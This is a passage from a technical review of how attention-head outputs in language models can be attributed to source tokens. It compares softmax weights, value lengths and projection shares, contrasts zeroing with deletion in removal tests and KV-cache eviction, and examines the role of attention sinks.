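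They tested the method by ranking input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the correct answer's remaining probability twice, once with the embeddings of the top tokens zeroed and once with those of all the other tokens zeroed, and subtracted the first probability from the second. The table gives this difference aggregated over different numbers of top tokens, and higher is better. It includes the distance shares of Information Flow Routes and the better of two simple rankings by softmax weight.

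| Ranking method | Factual sentences | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective target | **28.1** | **74.8** | **30.2** |
| Softmax weights | 19.6 | 72.4 | 11.9 |
| Distance shares | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |

The effective target performed best on all three datasets, but on reading comprehension the plain weights were almost as good. The poor result for distance shares may not generalise, because Chen and colleagues found them nearly equal to their own method in a similar test on GPT-2 small. Both experiments rank tokens for a whole prediction, so they are indirect evidence about the sources of a single head.

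Chen and colleagues use both kinds of direction in one calculation. They first use the readout direction to divide the answer's logit among the model's components, and each component's credit among its sources. When they trace the credit further back, they use the direction of each attention layer's output to divide the credit of its heads. They show that this gives heavily attended sources that write little less credit than the weights do. They didn't compare the output's direction with an effective target, so their results don't show which is better deeper in the model.

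Like projection shares, shares along a readout direction become very large when contributions nearly cancel. Near-cancellation is more likely along a readout direction because it happens whenever the head output is nearly perpendicular to that direction, even if the output is long. Chen and colleagues therefore never let the divisor fall below 80% of the sum of the absolute contributions. Without this floor, their token ranking did no better than chance on 15 prompts, but the floor means that the shares don't always sum to one. A simpler solution is to report the contributions themselves, in logits, as LOCOS does.

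The same study found that some components get credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues traced the credit of the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small back to the heads that feed them, then repeated this on prompts in which no name occurs twice. One head that detects repeated names had its average share of the credit fall from 4.4% to 0.2%. Most of the strongest heads in the first layer kept similar shares, so their contribution is more like a constant. If a matched prompt exists, comparing the two can separate what a head writes for the task from what it writes anyway.

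### Attribution to learned features

A head's output may serve several purposes at once, and a single readout direction can represent only one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool that uses many directions together. For a given query position and source position, it splits the source's contribution to the head's output into pairs of learned features, one present at the source and the other written at the query position. Each feature written there serves as a readout direction, so the analyst can see what a source contributed before deciding what to look for.

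One example is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works on rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". The largest term in its output pairs the feature "the current token is a line break" with the feature "say a line break", so the head copies the line break. The rhyme between "gleam" and "dream" appears only in the features that determine the attention score. Projecting onto the line break's logit would have found the same contribution, but only if the analyst had thought to choose that token.

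This approach gives only a list of feature pairs, not a single share, and the list depends on how well the learned features describe the model's vectors. It also doesn't show whether later layers use a feature once the head has written it.

Luger and colleagues found a further complication that affects every measure of a source position's contribution. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", attends with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. It does so because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" dropped to 0.08. Whichever direction an analyst chooses, the share assigned to that position includes the effect of everything earlier layers wrote there, most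 of which may have come from other words.

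## What removing a source means, and what removal tests show

Researchers often test a measure of contribution by removing the sources it ranks highest and checking how much worse the model gets. But there are two ways to remove a source from a head, and the choice can change which source appears to matter most. Value zeroing sets the source's written vector to zero and keeps all the softmax weights. Deletion with renormalisation removes both the source's key and its value, so the remaining weights grow to sum to one again.

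### How each kind of removal changes the output

Zeroing source j removes the term uⱼ = αⱼvⱼ from the sum o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, leaving o − uⱼ. The output moves by the length of uⱼ, and its component along its original direction shrinks by the projection share. Zeroing tests favor the length and projection measures over softmax weights, because zeroing a short written vector changes the output little even if its softmax weight is large.

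Deletion also changes the other weights. Source j supplies a fraction αⱼ of the softmax's denominator. Without it, the denominator falls to 1 − αⱼ of its former size, and every other weight αₖ becomes αₖ / (1 − αⱼ). The new output is

o′ = (o − αⱼvⱼ) / (1 − αⱼ)

and subtracting the old output gives

o′ − o = (o − αⱼvⱼ − (1 − αⱼ)o) / (1 − αⱼ) = αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ) × (o − vⱼ)

*CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives the length of this change for value vectors before the output matrix is applied, and *ReST-KV* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives it with the output matrix included. Both papers are about choosing which tokens a model can drop from memory.

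The expression for o′ shows that deleting a source is the same as zeroing it and then multiplying the remaining output by 1/(1 − αⱼ). In the three-source example, this rescaling makes a large difference for source 1.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight | **70%** | 20% | 10% |
| Distance the output moves after zeroing | 0.16 | 0.28 | **0.32** |
| Distance the output moves after deletion | **1.32** | 0.26 | 0.32 |
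| Component along the old output after zeroing | 124% | 33% | 43% |
| Component along the old output after deletion | 414% | 41% | 47% |

Zeroing source 1 has the smallest effect of the three because its vector is short, but deleting it has by far the largest. Source 1 has 70% of the weight, so deleting it scales the other two sources' combined weight from 30% to 100%. Their weights more than triple, and the length of the output rises from 0.40 to 1.70.

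The effect of deleting a source depends on both its weight and how far its written vector is from the output. Source 2 has twice the weight of source 3 but a smaller effect, because its written vector is closer to the output. If all written vectors were equally far from the output, the effects of deletion would rank the sources by weight, since α/(1 − α) rises with α. This factor is 0.11 at a weight of 0.1, 1 at 0.5 and 19 at 0.95, so the two kinds of removal can differ greatly for heavily attended positions. For a source with a small weight and a vector much longer than the output, such as source 3, both kinds of removal move the output by almost the same distance.

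Deletion also measures whether the other sources can replace the deleted one. Suppose a head has two sources, each with a weight of one half and the same written vector. Zeroing one halves the output, but deleting it changes nothing because the other source's weight rises to one. Each source supplied half of the original output, so a source can contribute a lot even when deleting it has no effect.

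Deletion has the advantage of not depending on the choice of zero point. Adding the same vector to every written vector shifts o and vⱼ equally, so their difference doesn't change. If we add (1, 0) to all three written vectors, zeroing source 1 moves the output by 0.56 instead of 0.16, while deleting it still moves the output by 1.32. The result of a zeroing test can therefore depend on where a model stores its biases.

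### Gates before and after normalisation

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, describe the same difference with gates, which are adjustable numbers attached to the sources. A gate gⱼ outside the softmax multiplies the finished weight, so the head writes Σⱼ αⱼgⱼvⱼ. A gate inside the softmax acts before normalisation, and the weight becomes

αⱼgⱼ / Σₖ αₖgₖ

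Fully closing one outer gate zeroes that source's value, while fully closing one inner gate deletes the source. Setting all the outer gates to one half halves the output, but doing the same with the inner gates leaves it unchanged because they cancel.

As already derived for small changes, slightly closing an outer gate shortens the output in proportion to the source's projection share, while slightly closing an inner gate shortens it in proportion to the projection share minus the softmax weight.

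Gu and colleagues argue that only the inner gate represents removal, because an outer gate leaves the source's key in the softmax denominator. That is correct for asking what the head would do without the source. But the outer gate is more suitable for measuring how much the source added to an output the head has already computed, because the attention weights are already fixed.

### Removing the highest- and lowest-ranked sources

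Cunningham and Muça Cirone used value zeroing to compare measures in four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The texts were school maths problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, of at most 512 tokens each. For every source in every head, they averaged a measure over all query positions that could attend to that source. They then zeroed a fraction of the sources in each layer, starting from the first, so the damage in one layer carried over into the next.

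The procedure gives two tests that DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 for explanations of text classifiers. The comprehensiveness test removes the highest-ranked sources, which should make the model much worse if the ranking is good. The sufficiency test removes the lowest-ranked sources, which should do the model little harm if the ranking is good. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured harm as the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the actual next tokens.

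They compared four rankings:

- the softmax weight, α
- the length of the weighted written vector, α‖v‖
- that length divided by the length of the whole layer's output
- the absolute value of the source's share of the whole layer's output

On the maths problems, the absolute share did best in both tests, for every model and every removal rate. The weights did worst, and the two length measures fell in between. The order was broadly the same on web pages, but the curve for the weights in DeepSeek-7B had a different shape in the test that removed the top sources.

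Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ran the sufficiency test with Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when they ranked sources by absolute share. The paper presents all these results as curves rather than tables, and its conclusions are more about how the measures rank than about the size of the gaps between them.

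Another check pooled all layers into one ranking instead of removing the same fraction from each layer. The absolute share still did better in most cases, but by a smaller margin, and the results became unstable in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

### What the zeroing tests can support

Length does better than weight in these tests partly because zeroing a source moves the head's output by α‖v‖, which is the length itself, while α alone leaves out the size of v. Weight also does worse because the removal threshold applies to a whole layer. Every head's weights sum to one even if the head writes very little, so ranking by weight can place many of the removals in heads that hardly affect the layer's output.

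The improvement from length to absolute share is more informative. Two sources with equally long weighted vectors move the output equally far when zeroed, whatever their directions. If removing the one that points along the layer's output raises perplexity more, direction matters to the rest of the model. Some of the improvement may still come from removing many sources together, because their components perpendicular to the output tend to cancel, while components along it with the same sign add up.

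Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute the small gain from dividing by the layer's output length to differences in how much heads influence the layer. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because the divisor is the same for every head at a given query position. Dividing by it only changes how much each query position counts in the average, so that positions where the layer's output is short count more.

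The tests also leave out two main attractions of the projection measure, which are that its shares have signs and that they sum to one. The tests use absolute shares, which don't sum to one and which treat a source with a share of −20% as being as important as one with a share of 20%, so they provide no evidence that the sign means anything. They also average over query positions, so a source that matters a great deal to one later token and to no others gets a low score. A researcher who wants to explain a single output needs a measure that works for one query position, and the tests don't examine that case directly.

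### When attention sinks can be removed

In the main tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone protected attention sinks from removal. They counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the marker at the beginning of the text exceeded 0.95. They argue that sinks carry little information about the text, and that removing them would penalise the weight and length rankings for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

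In an appendix, Cunningham and Muça Cirone repeat the tests without this protection. Removing the sources with the largest weights made the models collapse immediately. Removing those with the largest absolute shares damaged the models more gradually, because that ranking placed the sinks lower. The paper treats the collapse as a fault of the weights, which it describes as "erroneously identifying" sinks as the most critical tokens.

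This reading is reasonable if the aim is to find the words that a prediction draws on. A sink receives a large weight on almost any text, so a reader learns nothing about the particular text from seeing it at the top of the list. Someone asking why a model gave a certain answer to a maths problem would want to see the relevant numbers in the problem instead.

By the comprehensiveness test, though, the weights did better than the shares. Removing the most important sources should cause the most damage, and removing the sinks, which the weights rank first, caused catastrophic damage. If a model stops working without a source, it is odd to call a ranking wrong for putting that source first. It is reasonable to exclude sinks, but then the main result applies only to the remaining sources.

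The collapse is also weak evidence that the weights rank all the sources well, because a list with the first token at the top and the rest in random order would pass the same test. The protected tests are better for comparing the rest of the ranking, and the absolute shares did better in them. These results suggest that the weights identify sinks as important, but absolute shares order the other sources better under value zeroing.

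The sufficiency test without protection shows the opposite kind of error, in which sources the model needs get low scores. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them low. Removing the lowest-ranked sources therefore removed these sinks early and damaged the model.

Zeroing a sink is harmful even though the vectors it writes are often short and zeroing doesn't redistribute its weight. Part of the damage may come from changes in later softmax weights, because the tests zero values in many layers and each zeroing step keeps the weights fixed only in its own layer. The first token can read only from itself, so zeroing its value in a head removes everything that head writes at the first position. This changes the first token's vector, and therefore its key, in later layers, which can change how much weight other positions give it.

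### Deleting tokens from a model's memory

Work on efficient text generation provides evidence from actual deletions. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text. *ForesightKV* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes up 4.5 gigabytes in Qwen3-4B at 32,000 tokens. Eviction methods save memory by permanently deleting some of the keys and values, and the softmax then normalises over the rest.

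Many of these methods rank tokens by softmax weight. H2O adds up the weights a token has received from earlier queries, TOVA uses the weight from the latest query, and SnapKV averages the weights from a window of recent queries. The rankings are used to predict which tokens will matter to later queries, which is harder than measuring what a source contributed to an existing output. A poor result can therefore reflect a failure to predict later use rather than a failure to measure past contributions.

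Deleting a token also doesn't remove everything it contributed to the model, because later positions may already have read from it and stored its information in their own keys and values. Gu and colleagues point out that isolated facts such as passwords may remain only in their original entries. They distinguish between relevance, meaning that a query reads from an entry, and redundancy, meaning that the remaining cache could supply the same information. A measure of contribution can help assess relevance and still be a poor guide to redundancy.

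Eviction methods generally avoid deleting sinks. Gu and colleagues always keep a few of them, along with the most recent tokens. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, give sinks an infinite score so that they are never deleted. They multiply every other token's score by the length of its value vector, because they argue that this length determines how much the token adds to the residual stream. That is the effect of zeroing a value vector, but their method deletes tokens, so the formula would need to use the value vector's distance from the head's output instead of its length.

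### Whether value vectors improve the choice

Goel and colleagues made the closest comparison of rankings with and without values. They replaced αⱼ in the deletion formula with the scores from H2O, TOVA or SnapKV, normalised to sum to one where necessary. They fed prompts to the models in blocks of 128 tokens and deleted tokens whenever the cache exceeded its limit. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average score over 16 long-text tasks in the LongBench benchmark. With the full cache, the model scored 49.20.

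| Cache limit and method | Weights only | Weights and values |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, H2O | 16.89 | **33.31** |
| 2,048 tokens, TOVA | 37.52 | **38.19** |
| 2,048 tokens, SnapKV | 39.60 | **40.05** |
| 4,096 tokens, H2O | 26.37 | **40.42** |
| 4,096 tokens, TOVA | 41.49 | **42.24** |
| 4,096 tokens, SnapKV | 45.18 | **45.34** |

Adding values helped every time, but by less than one point for the two better methods. The improvement was much larger for H2O, which did very badly on its own in this setting. TOVA tests the formula most directly because its scores are the softmax weights at one query. H2O and SnapKV combine weights from several queries, so for them the formula does not give the exact change in any single output.

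The pattern was similar in a smaller Llama model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, adding values raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B from 38.24 to 38.57 with TOVA and from 40.60 to 41.30 with SnapKV. The gains at the same limit were somewhat larger in Qwen2.5-7B, from 29.99 to 30.98 with TOVA and from 31.69 to 33.19 with SnapKV.

Even with TOVA, the formula is exact only for deleting one token at a time. Suppose only two tokens hold a certain fact. Deleting either one might change little, but deleting both would lose the fact, and their separate scores would not show this. Consistent with this, Goel and colleagues found that their method worked better when they processed prompts in blocks of 32 tokens, and so deleted fewer tokens at once.

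Goel and colleagues also tested a formula that needs less computation because it replaces the head's output with the plain average of the stored value vectors. With SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 40.73 and 45.75 at the two limits, slightly above the exact version. So using the values seems to help mainly by protecting tokens with unusual values, and the precise distance to the output may not matter.

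An and colleagues use the exact distance and report gains over the best earlier methods of 2.58% on LongBench and 15.2% on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks in long texts. Their method also smooths the scores over time and across neighbouring positions, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the deletion formula.

None of these eviction methods ranks tokens by projection share, so they don't test it against the weights. The formulas give a reason to doubt that it would work well for choosing which tokens to evict. If a source's written vector equals the head's output, its projection share equals its softmax weight, which could be large. But deleting that source doesn't change the output, because the remaining sources average to the same vector. The deletion formula gives high scores to sources that differ from the output, while projection share is higher for sources that align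 with it.

### The case for ranking by weight alone

Dong and colleagues defend ranking by weight by stating that deleting the tokens with the lowest weights has the least effect on an upper bound for the output. Suppose we delete a group of sources with total weight W from a head. Let a be the weighted average of their written vectors and b the weighted average of the ones that remain. The old output was Wa + (1 − W)b and the new one is b, so the output moves by W‖b − a‖. If no written vector is longer than some limit V, this distance is at most 2WV. If we know nothing else about the written vectors, deleting the sources with the smallest total weight gives the lowest bound on the change.

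But the source with the smallest bound is not always the one whose deletion changes the output least. In the three-source example, the longest written vector has length 3.16, so the bounds for deleting each source are 4.43, 1.26 and 0.63. Source 3 has the smallest weight and therefore the smallest bound, but deleting it changes the output by 0.32, while deleting source 2 changes it by only 0.26. The bound is a good reason to use weights when the values are unknown, but knowing the values can allow a better choice.

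Dong and colleagues then tested how well attention weights could select tokens if future weights were known. Using complete reasoning texts, they calculated how much attention each token would receive in later blocks. At each step, they kept the tokens with the highest peak attention in those blocks. With a cache of 1,024 tokens and a deletion every 256 tokens, this raised the loss of Qwen3-4B by 7%, compared with 27% for H2O and 41% for SnapKV. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, the increase was under 2%.

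A real system can't use this method, because it requires the rest of the text. But it shows that weights alone can select tokens very well when the weights come from the later queries that attend to those tokens. Much of the damage from H2O and SnapKV therefore comes from using past weights to predict future ones. Dong and colleagues did not add values to the ranking based on future weights, so values might reduce the loss further.

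They also trained a small network to predict the future ranking. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 51.7 when the network received keys, values and past attention, and 37.5 when it received only past attention. On the 2025 competition, the scores were 40.9 and 22.9. The ranking that the network learned to predict contained only attention weights, so keys and values evidently helped it predict where the model would attend. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of keys from that of values, and it doesn't test whether a token's value should count in the definition of its importance.

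### Small deleted weights and large errors

Removing sources with a small total weight can still change the output substantially. Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, tested Llama-3-8B after H2O had reduced a cache of 4,096 tokens to 128. The deleted tokens had held less than 8% of the softmax weight on average, but the error in the attention output averaged more than 20% of the output's norm and exceeded 60% in some of the first layers.

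Li and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' directions. They found that the average of the deleted vectors (a in the bound) was nearly perpendicular to the average of the remaining ones (b). Renormalising increases the weight on the remaining sources, but their average still points along b, so the part of the output that pointed along a is still missing.

Direction alone probably doesn't explain a 20% error. If a and b had the same length and were perpendicular, deleting 8% of the weight would cause an error of about 12%. To reach 20%, the deleted average would have to be about twice as long as the remaining one. Differences between layers could explain part of the gap, since the 8% and the 20% are separate averages over the whole network. The lengths may also matter, particularly if the remaining tokens include a heavily attended sink with a short vector.

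Li and colleagues tried two remedies suggested by this finding, both starting from SnapKV. To choose the deleted tokens more carefully, they multiplied a token's weight by the distance between its value and a prediction from the tokens already deleted. To keep a summary of what those tokens would have added to the output, they stored averages and correlations of the deleted keys and values, used them to estimate the missing output, and added the estimate back with an appropriate weight. The table gives average LongBench scores for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 49.29 with its full cache.

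| Method | 128 tokens kept | 256 tokens kept | 512 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 43.21 | 45.50 | 47.29 |
| Better choice of tokens | 43.78 | 45.85 | 47.52 |
| Estimate of the missing output | 45.62 | 47.05 | 47.98 |
| Both | **46.38** | **47.59** | **48.27** |

As in the experiments by Goel and colleagues on the same model, using values to choose tokens improved on a good weight-based method by less than one point. Restoring part of the missing output helped about four times as much with 128 tokens and three times as much with 512. Adding back only the average deleted value, which is the same for every query, gained 0.94 points with 128 tokens. Most of the benefit came from adjusting the estimate to the current query.

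Gu and colleagues likewise found that restoring information from deleted tokens works better inside the softmax than after it. They grouped the deleted tokens by content and put each group's average key and value back into the cache, so that the same softmax weighted them alongside the surviving tokens. This recovered the lost output much better than a separate learned memory whose output the model added after the softmax, and enlarging that memory didn't help. A separate memory has to estimate how much weight the deleted tokens would have received, whereas inside the softmax their average keys determine it directly.

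## Whether heavily attended first tokens matter

In many heads of current language models, most of the softmax weight goes to the first token, whatever the text is about. The three measures differ most on these tokens, called attention sinks, because the vector the head writes from them is usually short despite their large weight. Removal tests alone can't show how much the sinks matter, because model performance collapses without them even though they carry almost no information about the text.

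### Why sinks form

Softmax weights must sum to one, so when no position is relevant, a head puts its weight on one that adds very little to its output. BERT's heads do this with the separator token. In a left-to-right model, the first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) supports this explanation with a small task in which a model has to act only at a trigger token. The paper proves that a softmax model can do well on the task only if all the other positions attend strongly to a sink. As predicted, a trained model with one layer and one head put nearly all its weight on the first position everywhere except at the trigger. A model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, did about as well but gave the first position almost no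 weight.

The sink isn't always the first token. Zhang and colleagues looked for the text token that received the most attention in ten vision-language models. It was the first token for models built on Qwen3 and Mistral, a newline in the system prompt for one built on Qwen2.5, and a marker near the start of the prompt for Gemma 4.

In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several steps and read in both directions, the first position is not a natural place for a sink. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the sinks in these models move from step to step, often to a masked token.

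### How far the measures disagree

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran three Llama models on educational web pages and averaged the first token's weight and contribution over all layers and query positions.

| Model | Softmax weight | Weight × length | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Llama 3B | 0.708 | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Llama 1B | 0.632 | 0.147 | 0.243 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives an average of 71% of the softmax weight, but its projection share averages 14%. The projection share is the token's share of the whole layer's output, summed over all heads.

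The other figures need some caution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that projection lowers the first token's figure further than length does in every model, but in the 1B model projection gives the higher figure, 0.243 compared with 0.147. The 3B and 8B rows are also identical to three decimal places in all three columns, which is unlikely for different models, especially since most of the paper's entropy figures for them differ. The text gives 0.708 and 0.142 for the 8B model, so the 3B row is more likely to be the mistaken copy, but confirming this would require rerunning the measurement.

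The middle column may not contain shares. The paper defines this measure as the softmax weight times the length of the written vector, and its formula for the average doesn't divide by the total over all sources. If the calculation followed the formula, 0.159 is a length in the model's units and we can't compare it with the other two columns. In the projection column, positive and negative shares cancel when averaged. A token with a share of 60% at one query position and −40% at another averages 10%, although it matters at both.

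The sink is often the largest single source in a head even when sources are measured by the length of their weighted value vectors. Mudarisov and colleagues sorted heads by which position most often had the longest vector. It was the sink in about 51% of the heads in Gemma-7B and 60% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, the largest group was heads where neither the sink nor the current token most often had the longest vector. A sink with a weight of 0.7 and a value of length 0.2 adds a vector of length 0.14. If the remaining weight of 0.3 is spread evenly over a hundred tokens with values of length 1, each adds a vector of length 0.003.

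Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested which factors predict the first token's projection share in Llama-3.1-8B, using the same kind of regression as for later tokens. The softmax weight explained 7.9% of the variance, the cosine with the output 51.8%, and the product of cosine and relative length 72.5%. On maths problems, the figures were 8.5%, 49.6% and 68.9%. For later tokens, the softmax weight was the best single predictor.

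The paper's conclusion that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention scores goes too far. The weight is one of the three factors that make up the share, and multiplying the cosine by the weight raises the explained variance from 51.8% to 61.1%. The cosine also depends partly on the weight. As a head puts more weight on the sink, its output turns towards the sink's written vector, and at a weight of one the two point the same way. Some of the variance attributed to direction in the regression may therefore come from the weight. This effect is weaker for the whole layer's output, which the regression used, because the other heads also contribute to it.

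### Two readings of the short vector

One reading treats the sink as an inert place to put unused attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the argument in its simplest form by setting the sink's value to zero. If the sink has weight α, the other sources have a total weight of 1 − α, and the head writes

o = (1 − α)w

where w is the average of the other written vectors, weighted by their softmax weights rescaled to sum to one. The sink then works like a volume control. A weight of 0.9 on the sink reduces the output to a tenth of what the head would write without it, but doesn't change the output's direction.

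Real sinks come close to this. In the five models that Mudarisov and colleagues studied, the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary token's in the same head. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found a smaller difference in two diffusion models, where the sinks' value vectors had average lengths of 2.36 and 3.15, compared with 7.60 and 7.79 for other tokens.

On the other reading, the sink suppresses what the other sources write. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector tends to point slightly against the others, with a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2 in all five models. They suggest that the sink subtracts part of what a head's other sources have in common. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B after multiplying by the output matrix. The sink's written vector had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the other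 written vectors, whose average cosine with one another was about +0.2.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the sink's opposing vector could serve to remove the combined contribution of tokens unrelated to the head's function. The head gives small positive weights to hundreds of these tokens, and because their written vectors share a direction, their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

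### How the output's length depends on the sink's weight

Whether the opposition is large enough to matter is a question of arithmetic. Let v₁ be the sink's written vector, so that the head writes

o = αv₁ + (1 − α)w

Squaring the length gives

‖o‖² = α²‖v₁‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

where γ is the inner product of v₁ and w, and κ is the length of w. If the sink points against the other sources, γ is negative and the middle term shortens the output. One line of Cunningham and Muça Cirone's derivation has 2α(α − 1)γ instead, which would make the same opposition lengthen the output. Their next line and their main text have the correct sign.

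The equation is exact at any single query position. To predict how a head behaves across positions, Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat κ and γ as constants for that head. This approximation works reasonably well in Llama-3.1-8B, where the two linear fits it relies on had median R² values above 0.8 and 0.7 in most layers.

The output is shortest when

α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + ‖v₁‖²)

Suppose the other sources' vectors average to one of length 1, and the sink's vector has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with that average. Then γ is −0.04, and the output is shortest when the sink's weight is about 0.93.

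| Sink's weight | Output length | Output length with an empty sink | Sink's projection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.742 | 0.750 | −1% |
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.230 | 0.200 | 36% |
| 0.93 | **0.185** | 0.070 | 93% |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0 | 100% |

Cunningham and Muça Cirone are right that the output is not shortest when the sink takes all the weight, but in this example the dip is small, from 0.200 to 0.185. Almost all the shortening comes from the weight that the sink takes from the other sources, as the inert reading predicts.

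The third column shows what would happen if the sink's vector were exactly zero. With these values, when the sink's weight is below two thirds, the real vector makes the output slightly shorter than a zero vector would. When the sink is more heavily attended than that, the real vector makes the output longer, because it becomes a large part of the output.

The sink does suppress the part of the output that lies along w. When its weight is 0.93, the other sources contribute 0.07 in that direction and the sink subtracts 0.037, about half of that. The sink also adds a vector of length about 0.18 at right angles to w. The head therefore writes less of what its other sources have in common and more of a direction specific to the sink. This is closer to Cunningham and Muça Cirone's explanation than the total length suggests.

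The dip can also be larger than in the table. The paper's main text describes κ as the average length of the other written vectors, but the derivation requires the length of their average, which is smaller because the vectors partly cancel. For example, ten vectors of length 1 with cosines of 0.2 between them have an average of length 0.53. If the sink has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them, the output is shortest when the sink's weight is 0.80. Its length is then 0.155, more than a fifth below the 0.2 it has when the sink gets full weight.

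In the table, the sink's softmax weight and projection share agree at the shortest output, where both are 93%. They agree there because a small change in a source's weight leaves the output's length unchanged only if its projection share equals its weight. At lower weights, the projection share falls well below the weight. At a weight of 0.708, the average in Llama-3.1-8B, the share in this example would be 13%. That is close to the measured 14%, but probably by coincidence, since the measured figure averages over very different heads and refers to the whole layer's output.

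### Changing the sink's written vector

To test whether the first token's short value vector matters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied it by factors between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens rose steadily as the vector shrank. Shrinking an inert sink's value should have made little difference, so they conclude that sinks influence predictions by opposing the other tokens.

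The result is good evidence that the trained model uses the vector, but it doesn't show that the vector matters because it opposes other tokens. The sink adds a similar vector to a head's output on almost any text, so later layers may have come to depend on it as a constant, whichever way it points. Shrinking the value, like zeroing it, can also change the first token's keys in later layers. A more informative test would rotate the sink's value without changing its length, and apply the rotation only when later positions attend to it.

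As further evidence, Cunningham and Muça Cirone drew a cone around the average direction of the non-sink vectors, wide enough to contain 90% of them. In a head with the sink intact, short outputs lay outside this cone, but they moved inside it when the researchers set the sink's value to zero.

This would probably have happened even if the sink had no such purpose. Without the sink's vector, a head's output is a positively weighted sum of the remaining vectors. If those vectors lie in a cone narrower than a half-space, their sum lies in it too. The experiment confirms that the sink moves short outputs away from the direction the other sources share, but it doesn't show that this helps the model.

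Zhang, Xie and colleagues provide the best evidence for the inert reading. They added a dedicated sink token to a diffusion language model with half a billion parameters, which they initialised from Qwen2.5 and trained on 30 billion tokens. Every other token could attend to the sink token, which could attend only to itself. The model averaged 38.7 on five tests of reasoning and reading comprehension without the sink token and 46.8 with it. They then trained a version in which the sink token's value vector was zero in every layer, and it averaged 46.9.

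A sink can therefore be useful without adding anything to the head's output. The result for Llama is consistent with this, because Llama had already learned to use its sink's vector, while the diffusion model was trained with the zero value and could adapt to it. The two experiments suggest that a model needs somewhere to put unused attention, and that if the sink has a small vector after training, other parts of the model may depend on that vector.

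### Image tokens that act as sinks

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the image sinks in vision-language models add to each head's output, at the layer where those sinks receive the largest share of the attention on the image. They divided the length of the sinks' combined contribution by the length of the whole output, and did the same for the main text sink. They then calculated the cosine between the head's output with and without the image sinks' contribution.

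| Model | Image sinks' share of attention on the image | Image sinks' length relative to output | Text sink's length relative to output | Cosine without image sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% | 66% | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% | 52% | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% | 38% | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% | 49% | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | **120%** | 0% | **0.67** |
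| Gemma-4-E4B | 65% | **100%** | 0% | **0.41** |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 80% | **107%** | 0% | **0.02** |

In the first four models, the image sinks receive 29 to 77% of the attention on the image but supply only 3 to 16% of the output's length. Removing their contribution changes the output's direction by at most about 11 degrees. Their projection shares must also be small, because a source's projection share can't exceed the length of its contribution divided by the length of the output.

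The contrast between attention and length is smaller than it looks because the percentages have different denominators. The first column counts only attention on the image, while the second compares the sinks' contribution with everything the head writes, including what it reads from the text. When Zhang and colleagues edited the image sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention, the text sink's share of all the attention from the question rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, which is a rough estimate of the share the image sinks had held. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the rise was 10 points, about the same as the image sinks' 11% of the output length. Only InternVL3.5-8B shows a large gap, with a rise of 21 points and a relative length of 3%. The comparison is approximate because the rise is an average over several layers and the lengths come from one.

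The cosines also understate how much removing the image sinks changes the output. In these four models, the image sinks' values and the text sink's point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8. Since the text sink already supplies much of the output, removing the image sinks mostly reduces the output's length, which cosine doesn't measure.

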